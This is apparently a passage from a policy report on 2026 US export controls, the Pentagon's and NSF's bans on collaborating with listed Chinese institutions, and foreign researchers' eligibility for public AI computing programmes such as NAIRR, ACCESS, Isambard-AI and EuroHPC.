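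Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow problem that exposed a handful of minor software flaws. It said the government had known of those flaws before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also complained that the government had not given specific details of its concern. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI". If Anthropic was right about the other models, the order prevented very little, because an attacker could have switched to one of them.

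Other critics objected to the method. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the order did not improve safety and bypassed the voluntary review system for new models, which the White House had chosen only ten days earlier. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, wrote that the shutdown angered Europeans and hurt the people who defend computer networks.

Some suspected a political motive for the order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. These facts gave reason to doubt the security concern, though they do not prove it was a pretext. *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,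 suggests a less suspicious explanation for the order's reach. In its account, officials wanted to stop the release, and export law, which deals with foreigners, was the only tool immediately available.

### Does answering a prompt release technology?

The letter covered both sending the models out of the United States and releasing them to a foreign person. People who use Fable 5 over the internet send and receive text. The weights stay on the server, and users never see them, the model's architecture or its source code.

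Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release. In 2016 the bureau explained that a release has to reveal the technology, so potential access does not count, and briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count. The three cloud opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick signed the letter. Mayer Brown adds that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models", but that word dates from 1996 at the latest, well before the export of AI models was an issue.

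The department could answer that a rival can acquire a model's abilities without its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories do this.

A Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code but not the object code that a computer runs. Although a skilled engineer can, with much effort, partly reconstruct source code from object code, the rule does not treat handing over object code as a release. The essay therefore casts doubt on the idea that the possibility of distillation alone can make access to a model a release.

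The comparison works better for foreigners in the United States than for those abroad. Sending object code out of the country has always counted as an export, and only the rule on releases within the United States excludes it. For a user in Toronto or London, the case against the order depends more on the cloud opinions and on the fact that the model never leaves the server. An engineer who reverse-engineers object code also recovers something close to the original program, while distillation produces a new model with some of the original model's abilities and none of its weights. Legally, this makes distillation even less like a release of the original technology. It may be a worse security problem, though, since a copied ability can matter more than a copied file. But because distillation takes enormous numbers of queries, it would justify limits on heavy or suspicious use more easily than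 a ban that applies from a foreign customer's first query.

Rozenshtein also considers the theory that the model's answers are the controlled technology. The EAR cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, including some hacking tools, and a model might write such information for a user. This theory avoids the argument about release, because an answer clearly reaches the user. However, the letter named the models rather than any kind of answer, and it did not identify the controlled items that their answers might help someone build. A control on particular answers would also leave most uses of the model unrestricted.

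Anthropic had another possible defence, the exclusion for published information, which Harvard Law Review calls plausible. This defence looks weak because Fable is a closed model, and Anthropic has never released its weights to the public.

### Did the cited provisions reach every foreigner?

Even if access counted as an export, the department needed authority to restrict it for everyone. The letter cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter did not explain what military intelligence services would use the models for, or why a customer in Canada posed that risk.

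The order did not restrict Americans, so a foreign intelligence officer could still have used an American's account. This weakens an argument the department might have made, that a ban limited to a few countries would fail because an officer can easily open an account through a friendly country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

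The letter also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This section was a better basis for a worldwide rule because it does not depend on a list of hostile countries. But it authorises controls only on exports and transfers, so it does not settle the dispute over whether answering a prompt is either of those.

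Other laws were not easy substitutes. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them bars the government from restricting "informational materials", a term that may include a model's answers. An executive order on foreign threats to communications technology deals with imports. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead define the technical features of concern and publish a temporary entry on the control list, so that every developer knew the threshold in advance. That would address the complaint that the government had singled out one company in secret, but not the argument that export control law doesn't cover remote access.

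The only known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which makes legal software and employs developers in Canada. It sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington and sought an order overturning the directive, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that no entry on the control list covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company also invoked the protection for informational materials.

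The department withdrew the order a week later, before the court had ruled on these questions. Courts usually decline to rule on an order that no longer exists, so the withdrawal probably deprived Legion of a decision. It also left the department free to make the same claim again.

### Foreign researchers and government testers

Among researchers, the order most directly affected Anthropic's own foreign employees. They could not lawfully use Mythos 5 for two weeks, and the exemption of 26 June did not mention Fable 5. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could keep a model from some of the people needed to fix the fault that worried the government. He also expected a lasting control to make it very difficult for American AI companies to recruit abroad.

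Anthropic had to switch the models off for all users, so both foreign and American researchers outside the company lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. A safety researcher halfway through experiments on either model would have had to stop, or start again on another model and accept that the results might not be comparable.

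The effect on government testing bodies is less clear. The order's wording covered the British AI Security Institute like other foreign organisations, and the exemption of 26 June went to American ones. But testers often have separate arrangements with developers, and it is not known whether the institute lost its access. Any interruption seems to have been short. On 23 July the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of a Chinese model's hacking abilities. They compared the model with leading closed American models, which they had tested with the usual safeguards turned off. A lasting order like that of 12 June could prevent an ally from doing this sort of work.

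### The remote access rule of November 2026

The next major rule again covered chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

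The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows the centre will supply a significant amount of computing to organisations based in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The operator also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers on that scale after the chips arrive. Centres that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. The bureau will decide applications case by case, and it exempts systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

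The bureau restricted the shipment or transfer of the chips according to how the data centre would use them. It did not need the Remote Access Security Act because it did not declare that renting out a computer is an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule considerably narrows the cloud opinions without overturning them. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

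The new test is much narrower than the June order. It depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a Chinese citizen working at a German university does not trigger it. It also applies only above a computing limit far beyond the scale of most academic work. The 25 H100s that a group needs to load a trillion-weight model are about 3 per cent of that limit. American public computing centres fall outside the rule because their chips stay in the country. British and European centres that use American chips could be covered, but only if they supplied Chinese organisations with far more computing than a typical safety project uses.

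## 2019 to 2026: from disclosure rules to bans on listed institutions

Agencies that fund research can attach conditions that limit a professor's foreign contacts, even on work that export law doesn't restrict, including research that everyone involved intends to publish. In 2019 American funders mostly asked researchers to disclose foreign ties. By 2026 the Pentagon had stopped funding research done with listed foreign institutions, and NSF planned to do the same.

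### Disclosure as a test of honesty

NSF first consulted JASON, an independent group of scientists that has advised the government on defence since 1960. In its December 2019 report, *Fundamental Research Security*, JASON accepted that some researchers had hidden foreign commitments, but found that the scale of the problem was poorly defined and that universities and agencies did not share an understanding of the risks.

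JASON recommended treating disclosure as part of research integrity. The university and NSF would investigate a scientist who concealed a foreign post or grant, with penalties like those for scientific misconduct. JASON supported NSDD-189 and advised against restricting areas of fundamental research through new categories of controlled unclassified information. Under this approach, a professor could hold a post in Beijing if the funder knew about it and found no conflict with the grant.

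President Trump extended disclosure rules across the government in National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which he signed on 14 January 2021, six days before leaving office. It required agencies to collect information about researchers' other funding, jobs and affiliations, and any participation in foreign talent programmes. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run a research security programme that covers computer security, foreign travel, insider threats and, where appropriate, export control training. The Biden administration kept the memorandum and wrote the guidance for carrying it out.

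The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 barred senior researchers on federal grants from belonging to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". A programme meets that definition if it involves something improper, such as handing over intellectual property without permission or concealing membership, and if its sponsor is either in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea or on certain Pentagon lists. The act also requires security training for researchers, and universities must report to NSF each year any support of $50,000 or more from those four countries. Agencies may not discriminate by national origin when applying these rules.

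NSF was slow to add all these requirements to its forms. It told applicants that, from 2 December 2025, senior researchers had to certify that they had completed the training, and universities had to declare any contract with a Confucius Institute, a language and culture centre backed by the Chinese government. NSF's *Policies and Procedures* also requires lead researchers to certify every year that they do not belong to a malign talent programme.

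Until 2026, NSF judged most foreign ties case by case. In 2024 it began a trial called TRUST, starting with proposals in quantum science. Reviewers checked whether applicants held positions at listed organisations or had failed to disclose anything, and whether the work had possible military uses. If they found a risk, the university could propose ways to reduce it.

### The Pentagon's ban

The Pentagon keeps a list of foreign institutions that it connects with improper technology transfer, espionage or foreign armed forces. The list is named after section 1286 of the defence act for fiscal 2019, and the Pentagon first published it in 2023. At that time, a tie to a listed university did not automatically end a project. Officials used a decision matrix, which matched kinds of foreign tie with responses, and could often accept the research if the university doing it took precautions.

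Critics in Congress thought this had changed too little. In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported finding about 1,400 papers, published over two years, that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations that the committee linked to China's defence research and industry. The count was good evidence that collaboration with such organisations had continued under the matrix, but it did not measure what the partners gained beyond what they would have learned by reading the papers.

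The defence act for fiscal 2026 replaced this discretion with a rule that bars the Pentagon from funding fundamental research done in collaboration with institutions on the Section 1286 list. On 23 July 2026 the list grew to 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, and the additions included Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

The Pentagon's own instructions go further. In *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities*, a notice to researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, Washburn (2026) explains that the 2026 matrix draws on 13 lists, most importantly the Section 1286 list, the Commerce Department's Entity List and the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The matrix also bars research that uses equipment from a listed organisation. Nebraska told its Pentagon-funded researchers to stop any barred collaborations immediately. It also advised against putting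 equipment from listed organisations in shared laboratories, even if no federal money pays for it, because federally funded work might take place there.

The same notice tells researchers who have or expect Pentagon funding to stop using Anthropic's models, which the Pentagon has banned in connection with its grants. A safety researcher with a Pentagon grant may therefore be unable to use an American company's models or work with Chinese colleagues.

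### NSF's letter of 8 July

NSF announced its own ban in a letter to the research community numbered NSF 26-022 and titled *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. The government had already decided that the listed organisations warranted restrictions, and NSF concluded that reducing the risk project by project was "not sufficient". The planned policy has three parts:

1. NSF will not fund an organisation for the purpose of doing research in collaboration with restricted entities or their employees.
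2. Senior and key personnel may not collaborate with a restricted entity or its employees on the research that NSF funds.
3. For as long as the award lasts, those personnel may not hold a position with a restricted entity or receive research support from one.

The second part applies only to the NSF project, so a professor could still use other money to write a paper with a colleague at a listed university. The third part applies to everything the professor does. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* warns that this includes unpaid and voluntary posts. When submitting a proposal, researchers and university officials must certify that they comply.

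The ban depends on where people work, not on their citizenship. It covers an American employed at a listed university in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen employed at Berkeley. The deemed export rule, by contrast, depends on citizenship and permanent residency.

The ban did not take effect on 1 October 2026, the first day of fiscal 2027, although that date appeared in several universities' notices. NSF had tied the ban to a new edition of its grant manual, the Guidance on Financial Assistance, whose first draft it announced in June in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The draft drew more than 3,200 comments, according to *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026). NSF published notice of a revised version on 28 October and took comments until 27 November. On 4 December, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026)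 still described the restrictions as proposed, so there is no final wording yet.

NSF had not finished writing the rule by early September, but Washburn reported that it had already started applying the restrictions in some reviews of proposals and awards. A researcher could therefore lose a grant before the rule was final.

### Whether co-authorship counts

Nobody outside NSF yet knows whether co-authoring a paper counts as collaboration. The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* reports that NSF indicated the policy "may have implications for co-authorship". NSF had not defined collaboration, but Kentucky's research office thought NSF was interpreting the term broadly.

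The October revision settled some of the uncertainty. FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 American biological societies, thanked NSF for tying the ban to specific government lists and for protecting conferences and exchanges that involve open and reciprocal sharing of scientific information. A talk at an international meeting therefore seems to be allowed, but a joint paper is harder to classify because it may result from an open exchange or from months of work on the same experiment.

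Suppose a doctoral student helps build an interpretability tool on an NSF grant in New York, then takes a job at a listed university before the paper is finished. On Rochester's reading, the supervisor cannot continue the NSF-funded work with the former student. It is less clear whether the student's name can stay on the paper for work already done. Removing it would conflict with ordinary rules on scientific credit.

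The NIH has already treated co-authorship as a foreign tie. Ifeng's *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, cites a report in *Science* that some NIH-funded researchers needed advance approval for papers with authors at foreign institutions, even when all the research had taken place in the United States.

Universities have a strong financial reason to read the term widely. The law firm Steptoe points out that a false certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act, a civil law that imposes heavy damages on people who knowingly or recklessly deceive the government to obtain its money. The firm is unsure whether the ban will apply to existing awards. It advises universities to check joint publications, visiting scholars and data sharing, and to move grant applications from individual professors to a central office. An administrator risks more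 by wrongly allowing a collaboration, which may expose the university to a fraud investigation, than by wrongly blocking a harmless paper, which may lead to an argument with a professor.

### Which Chinese AI institutions the ban reaches

NSF's appendix names 12 lists, according to Ohio State University. Several government departments maintain these lists for different reasons, and some of the lists deal with sanctions or access to the American telecommunications market. Science described the ban as covering "nearly all Chinese research institutions", in a report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*.

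That was too broad for AI in mid-July, when Ifeng checked five of China's leading universities and found that none was listed as a whole. Nine days later, the Section 1286 list was expanded, which changed the status of at least two of them. The table covers a selection of 11 institutions prominent in Chinese AI research, because no official ranking exists.

| Institution | American listing |
|---|---|
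| Beihang University | Entity List, 2001 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Entity List, 2020 |
| University of Science and Technology of China | Entity List, 2024 |
| Zhipu, a model developer | Entity List, January 2025 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Entity List, March 2025 |
| Baidu | Section 1260H list |
| Fudan University | Section 1286 list, July 2026 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Section 1286 list, July 2026 |
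| Tsinghua University | none for the whole university in mid-July 2026 |
| Peking University | none for the whole university in mid-July 2026 |
| Zhejiang University | none for the whole university in mid-July 2026 |

By this count, the United States had listed at least eight of the 11 by the end of July. The three possible exceptions matter because they are among the strongest Chinese universities in the field. But an American group planning a three-year project with one of them cannot assume that its status will stay the same. Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong were not on the Section 1286 list when NSF announced its policy, but they were on it about two weeks later.

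### Pressure from Congress and objections from universities

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee, called NSF's policy "commendable and commonsense". Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, quotes him as urging every federal agency to follow the Pentagon and NSF. He argued that taxpayers should not pay for work with organisations that the government considers security risks or human rights abusers. This is a reasonable argument about public money, and it does not require proof that any particular project leaked something. But the ban treats a company listed for its part in repression in Xinjiang the same as a weapons laboratory, even though the company may pose no special risk as a partner in mathematics.

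The White House budget office had meanwhile proposed rules for all federal grants, including a ban on using federal money for "covered foreign collaborations". The American Council on Education (2026), which represents universities, cited this clause in its comments on NSF's draft. It objected to NSF adopting other parts of the budget office's proposal before the proposal was final, including one that would have stopped researchers from charging publication costs to their grants. NSF removed those parts in October, and Knott reports that Congress barred the budget office from taking further action on its own rule until 11 December.

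NSF kept the ban on restricted entities. McKenzie describes the revised proposal as watered down, but research organisations still warned that it could complicate compliance for universities and discourage partnerships that benefit the United States. Their objections varied in strength. FASEB accepted a ban tied to named lists as a targeted measure, and its first remaining requests concerned cancelled grants and publication costs.

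CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* reported in July that the State Department was also cracking down on universities that took money from organisations on American watch lists. Reports in August that the administration had told about 30 universities to audit their foreign ties remain unconfirmed. Gifts and contracts from listed organisations raise a somewhat different problem from joint research. A university can take the money without sharing any knowledge, but the funder may expect something in return.

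### China's response and its own controls

Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published the fullest Chinese reply within a week of NSF's letter. In *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, Hu Dingkun (2026) argued that NSF had stretched the lists far beyond their purpose. None of them had prohibited joint research before. The Entity List controls exports, and export law exempts published fundamental research. The Section 1260H list keeps companies out of the Pentagon's supply chain, and the telecommunications list keeps certain products off the American market.

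Hu Dingkun was right about the lists, but a funder can refuse to pay for something that remains legal. The argument is better understood as a criticism of treating a listing as evidence of danger. When the Commerce Department puts a university on the Entity List, it requires a licence to send goods and technology there, without deciding that a joint paper on pure mathematics is dangerous.

Hu Dingkun also predicted that researchers would avoid unlisted Chinese partners and projects without NSF money, which is plausible given the surveys of scientists after the China Initiative. As evidence that separation does not work, he cited a report by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint. It found that the number of papers with both American and Chinese authors fell by 20 per cent between 2017 and 2024, while China's standing in research continued to rise. Those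 figures cannot show how fast China would have advanced with more collaboration, and the study of Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans found that the quality of their papers fell.

In August, China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) quoted critics who feared "near-complete decoupling" of the two countries' scientists. Neither newspaper is independent of the Chinese government, but American research organisations made some of the same objections.

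China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies when a controlled item leaves the country and when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides one to a foreign person or organisation. The latter rule resembles the American deemed export rule. A separate catalogue of restricted technologies has included some AI since August 2020, notably systems that recommend content based on users' data. That addition gave the Chinese government a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

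Officials have also applied these powers to companies and people. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, complied with China's technology export rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. Under rules from 2018, scientists who need to submit government-funded data to a foreign journal must first give the data to their own institution.

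China also has a list it can use to forbid collaboration. In October 2025 it put TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they work, on its unreliable entity list and barred Chinese organisations and individuals from cooperating with it. An American researcher with a willing partner in Shanghai may therefore need permission from both governments. Removing the American ban would restore only part of the lost collaboration, because the Chinese limits would remain.

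### Do the bans fit NSDD-189?

Both bans limit who may take part in unclassified, federally funded research, so they are consistent with NSDD-189 only if a statute provides for them.

In the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress prohibited the Pentagon from funding work with institutions on the Section 1286 list, so that part of the ban fits the directive's exception for restrictions set by statute. It still departs from the reasoning behind the directive. The Corson panel would have restricted foreign researchers' participation only in technologies that met its four criteria. The 2026 ban applies to every subject the Pentagon funds, so a mathematician with Pentagon money cannot work on any theorem with a colleague at Fudan.

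The rest of the Pentagon's matrix has a less certain legal basis. Congress has separately restricted federal spending on equipment from Huawei and several other Chinese companies, which covers some of the ban on equipment. For collaborations with organisations that appear only on the other 12 lists, the Pentagon would need another statute or have to rely on its general power to set grant terms.

NSF's ban depends much more on that general power. In its letter, NSF justified the policy by citing the government's earlier decisions about the listed organisations and the benefits of matching the Pentagon. The defence act does not authorise NSF's ban, because it governs the Pentagon's money, not NSF's.

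NSF could reply that it is not restricting research but choosing what to fund, and that a university that dislikes the terms can turn down the grant. This argument is fairly strong for the first part of the policy, because a funder has always been free to reject a proposal for a joint project. It is weak for the second part, which limits whom researchers may work with after they have won an award. NSDD-189 applies specifically to federally funded research, and agencies usually restrict such research through funding terms, so the directive's last sentence would protect very little if those terms did not count as restrictions.

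The law that founded NSF lets it set conditions on its grants, and NSF could cite that law as the applicable statute. But other funding agencies have similar powers. If a general power to set grant conditions satisfied the exception, an agency could impose almost any restriction without classifying the work, and the directive would have achieved nothing.

The CHIPS and Science Act is a better candidate, though still not a good one. It bans malign talent programmes and bars companies on the Section 1260H list from a few named programmes, including those of NSF's technology directorate. Because Congress named particular programmes, it probably did not mean to authorise a ban across all of NSF. The act also requires that agencies' rules on talent programmes not prevent open scientific exchanges, unless an institution on the Section 1286 list funds, organises or manages them. NSF could argue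 that Congress therefore expected harsher treatment of those institutions. But the exception only lifts a limit on rules about talent programmes, and does not authorise NSF to make a different kind of rule.

The third part of NSF's policy is easier to defend. A second job or a foreign grant can create a conflict of interest whatever the subject of the research, and funders regulated such conflicts long before the current dispute with China. The second part most likely conflicts with the text of NSDD-189. If NSF counts co-authorship as collaboration, it will also restrict the "reporting" of research, which the directive protects.

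A university could not easily win a lawsuit on this ground. NSDD-189 is a president's instruction to agencies, which courts do not normally enforce for outsiders, and a president can revise it at any time. Congress could also settle the matter by passing the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), which Moolenaar introduced in the House on 19 May, seven weeks before NSF's letter. The bill would forbid using any federal research award to collaborate with an organisation on a government restricted list. That would give NSF the statute it lacks and extend the ban to the NIH, the Energy Department and every other federal research funder.

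## 2024 to 2026: publicly funded AI computers and who may use them

Public computing centres usually award time in GPU-hours (one chip used for one hour), and researchers log in over the internet. Because users don't have to visit the machine, each programme must decide whether to admit them by location, employer or citizenship. The main American, British and European programmes mostly use location and employer.

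### NAIRR and ACCESS

NSF launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR matches research projects with computers at universities and national laboratories, and with cloud time and model access that companies donate. It has no large computer of its own. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, but NSF decided to make NAIRR permanent. In September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, to run the portal, coordinate suppliers and train users. NSF reported that NAIRR had supported more than 800 research projects by then.

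*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five federally supported systems with H100s or closely related chips. Together they have 1,360 such chips, which users from other programmes also use. NAIRR also offers about 900 older A100s. Nvidia pledged $24 million of cloud computing, Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, according to NSF. These offers can change, and in January 2026 the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were on pause.

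A NAIRR proposal is less than three pages long, and at least two reviewers read it. Successful applicants have 12 months to use their computing time and must make their results openly available. The openness requirement suits most alignment research, but it is awkward for a group that discovers an easy way to remove a model's safeguards. There is no typical allocation. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, requests have no upper limit, and applicants must find funding for the research itself elsewhere.

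Some of the projects are safety research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which will let American researchers use a cluster in Illinois to examine the internal computations of large language models. Another group, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, found that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code.

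Everyone on a NAIRR project must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. Only a few of the machines are restricted to American citizens. A Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley can therefore use most of NAIRR, but a British researcher at Oxford cannot use any of it, even as a junior partner on an American project.

The Oxford researcher might be able to use some of the same chips through ACCESS, another NSF programme, which allocates time on NSF-funded computers. The project leader must be based in the United States but may add colleagues abroad. ACCESS also requires the leader to have a substantive role, so an American professor cannot lead a foreign group's project in name only. In one round in 2024, ACCESS awarded more than four million GPU-hours to 90 of the largest projects, or about 44,000 each on average, although some of these projects probably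 needed only ordinary processors.

### The dispute over Chinese logins

NSF tightened the rules for foreign collaborators in July 2025. On 1 October, ACCESS (2025) announced that its users must not be associated with state sponsors of terrorism or with organisations on four restricted-party lists. The lists are the Commerce Department's Entity List, the Pentagon's Section 1260H and Section 1286 lists, and a list of Chinese companies in which Americans may not invest.

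Three months later, John Moolenaar wrote to NSF on behalf of the House Select Committee on China (2026) to demand that it revoke all Chinese institutions' access. His staff had found Chinese military universities, including the National University of Defense Technology, on the ACCESS login page. Moolenaar feared that such institutions could train models on H100s in Texas without needing an export licence. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* (2026) confirmed that the page's menu listed dozens of Chinese institutions.

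The menu was weak evidence that anyone at those institutions had used the computers. It belongs to CILogon, a service that lets people sign in to many research websites with their university account. An institution appears on the menu because CILogon recognises its logins, whether or not anyone there has been given computing time. Moolenaar asked NSF for the records that would have shown who had used the computers, including the projects and allocations involved.

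NSF found some ineligible users and closed their accounts, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026). The committee did not disclose how many such users there were, where they worked or what they had run. The concern therefore had some basis, but the public cannot tell how much computing, if any, these users got.

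The changes that followed affected all foreign collaborators, whatever their country. ACCESS's *2026-02-24* (2026), the minutes of its executive council, records that NSF sent new requirements for managing international users on 19 February and allowed two weeks to carry them out. According to the following week's minutes, ACCESS's *2026-03-03* (2026), project leaders could no longer add international users themselves. ACCESS staff had to do it, and NSF wanted to know beforehand why the person needed the time. NSF now also reviews international users' affiliations every six months.

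### British, European and Energy Department machines

Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that came fully into service in July 2025. It has about four times as many chips of the H100's generation as the five NAIRR systems combined. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and its partner countries jointly buy supercomputers, allocates time on machines in several countries. The US Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform.

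| Programme | A leading machine | Typical allocation | Who may apply | Rule on foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI, 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months on the entry route | Researchers at organisations based in Britain | Depends on where the organisation is, not on citizenship |
| EuroHPC | JUPITER in Germany, about 24,000 GH200 chips | 5,000 GPU-hours for a company's first AI trial, 50,000 or more for larger projects | People and organisations in the EU and associated countries | Depends on location, not on citizenship |
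| Genesis Mission | Solstice in Illinois, planned with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips | No standard amount | National laboratories and approved partners | The department vets each user, and laboratories review foreign nationals individually |

The British and European rules resemble NAIRR's. A Chinese citizen employed in Munich can apply to EuroHPC, while an American in Boston ordinarily cannot. Each government mainly funds research on its own territory, so these limits have more to do with who benefits from public money than with security.

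Genesis is stricter because its platform may contain sensitive government data as well as chips. The executive order calls for strict vetting of users and collaborators, and for compliance with classification and export rules. It does not exclude people merely for being foreign. The Energy Department also has experience admitting foreign users case by case, because INCITE, its long-running competition for time on its largest computers, accepts proposals from researchers based abroad.

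### Employment, nationality and the CREATE AI Act

Two proposals in Congress would write NAIRR's user rules into law. The *CREATE AI Act*, which Todd Young and three other U.S. senators introduced in 2026, would admit researchers, teachers and students who are based in the United States and affiliated with a qualifying organisation. Universities, non-profit institutions, government bodies and small businesses with federal funding would qualify. The bill would exclude anyone employed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or authorised to act on their behalf, a list of countries it takes from a defence purchasing law.

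The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), dated 22 June, has similar rules on location and affiliation but omits the exclusion of foreign governments' employees. It would instead disqualify any institution that operates in a country of concern. The table compares the two texts with a simple ban on Chinese citizens, which neither contains.

| Would-be user | Ban on Chinese citizens | Senate bill | House text |
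|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley with no other job | Excluded | Eligible | Eligible |
| Chinese visiting scholar at MIT who is still on a Chinese ministry's payroll | Excluded | Excluded | Eligible if affiliated with MIT |
| American professor who also works for a Chinese government laboratory | Eligible | Excluded | Eligible under the user rules |
| American professor in New York whose university has a campus in Shanghai | Eligible | Eligible | Possibly excluded, with the whole university |

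An employment test targets people who have a present obligation to a foreign government, and citizenship is a poor indicator of that. It also doesn't exclude the many foreign students and postdoctoral researchers who have no such obligation. But a second job is harder to check than a passport, and may be discovered only if the user declares it. The Senate bill would make NSF's director responsible for enforcing the exclusion but doesn't explain how.

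The Senate wording also leaves unclear whether "employed by a foreign country" includes staff of state universities. Most leading Chinese universities belong to the state, so a visiting scholar on leave from Tsinghua might count. A narrower reading would cover only people who work for ministries, the armed forces and similar bodies. The choice of reading matters because academic visitors are much more common than visiting officials.

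The House text does require staff of the organisation operating NAIRR to be citizens, nationals or permanent residents of the United States. This would exclude a British engineer on a work visa but allow a Chinese engineer with a green card. There is a reasonable security argument for the limit, since system administrators can often see many users' files. But it would also cover the lawyers, ethicists and research-design experts on NAIRR's staff, who have no obvious need for such access.

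The House clause on operating in a country of concern could have the larger effect. New York University and Duke University have joint campuses in China. They could argue that these are separate Chinese institutions, but if that argument failed, the clause would bar their researchers in New York and North Carolina from NAIRR, regardless of nationality or work.

### Whether NSF's ban on listed institutions applies

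NSF's planned ban on collaborating with restricted entities (NSF 26-022) would affect some NAIRR projects. It would apply to the senior researchers on any project funded by an NSF grant, whichever computer they used.

It is less clear whether the ban applies when another funder pays for the research and NAIRR supplies only the computing time. According to the University of Rochester, the policy covers grants, contracts and "other assistance" that uses NSF's appropriated funds. Free time on a computer that NSF pays for looks like such assistance. Time that Microsoft donates, or that the Energy Department provides on its own machines, does not use NSF's funds in the same way, even though NSF helps to arrange it. On the most natural reading, the ban would therefore cover many NAIRR allocations but not all.

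A researcher at Fudan University already cannot log in to NAIRR, because Fudan is not based in the United States. The ban would matter if that researcher helped design the experiment, analysed the results or became a co-author. NSF has not settled whether the ban covers co-authorship, so the *General Research Security Requirements* of RPI, an engineering university in New York State, tells researchers to consult the university before submitting a paper with such a co-author.

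ACCESS already applies its own ban but checks fewer lists than the 12 in NSF's planned policy. Once that policy takes effect, a foreign colleague could be eligible for an ACCESS account but barred from the NSF-funded project the account was meant for.

### Alignment grants with computing time

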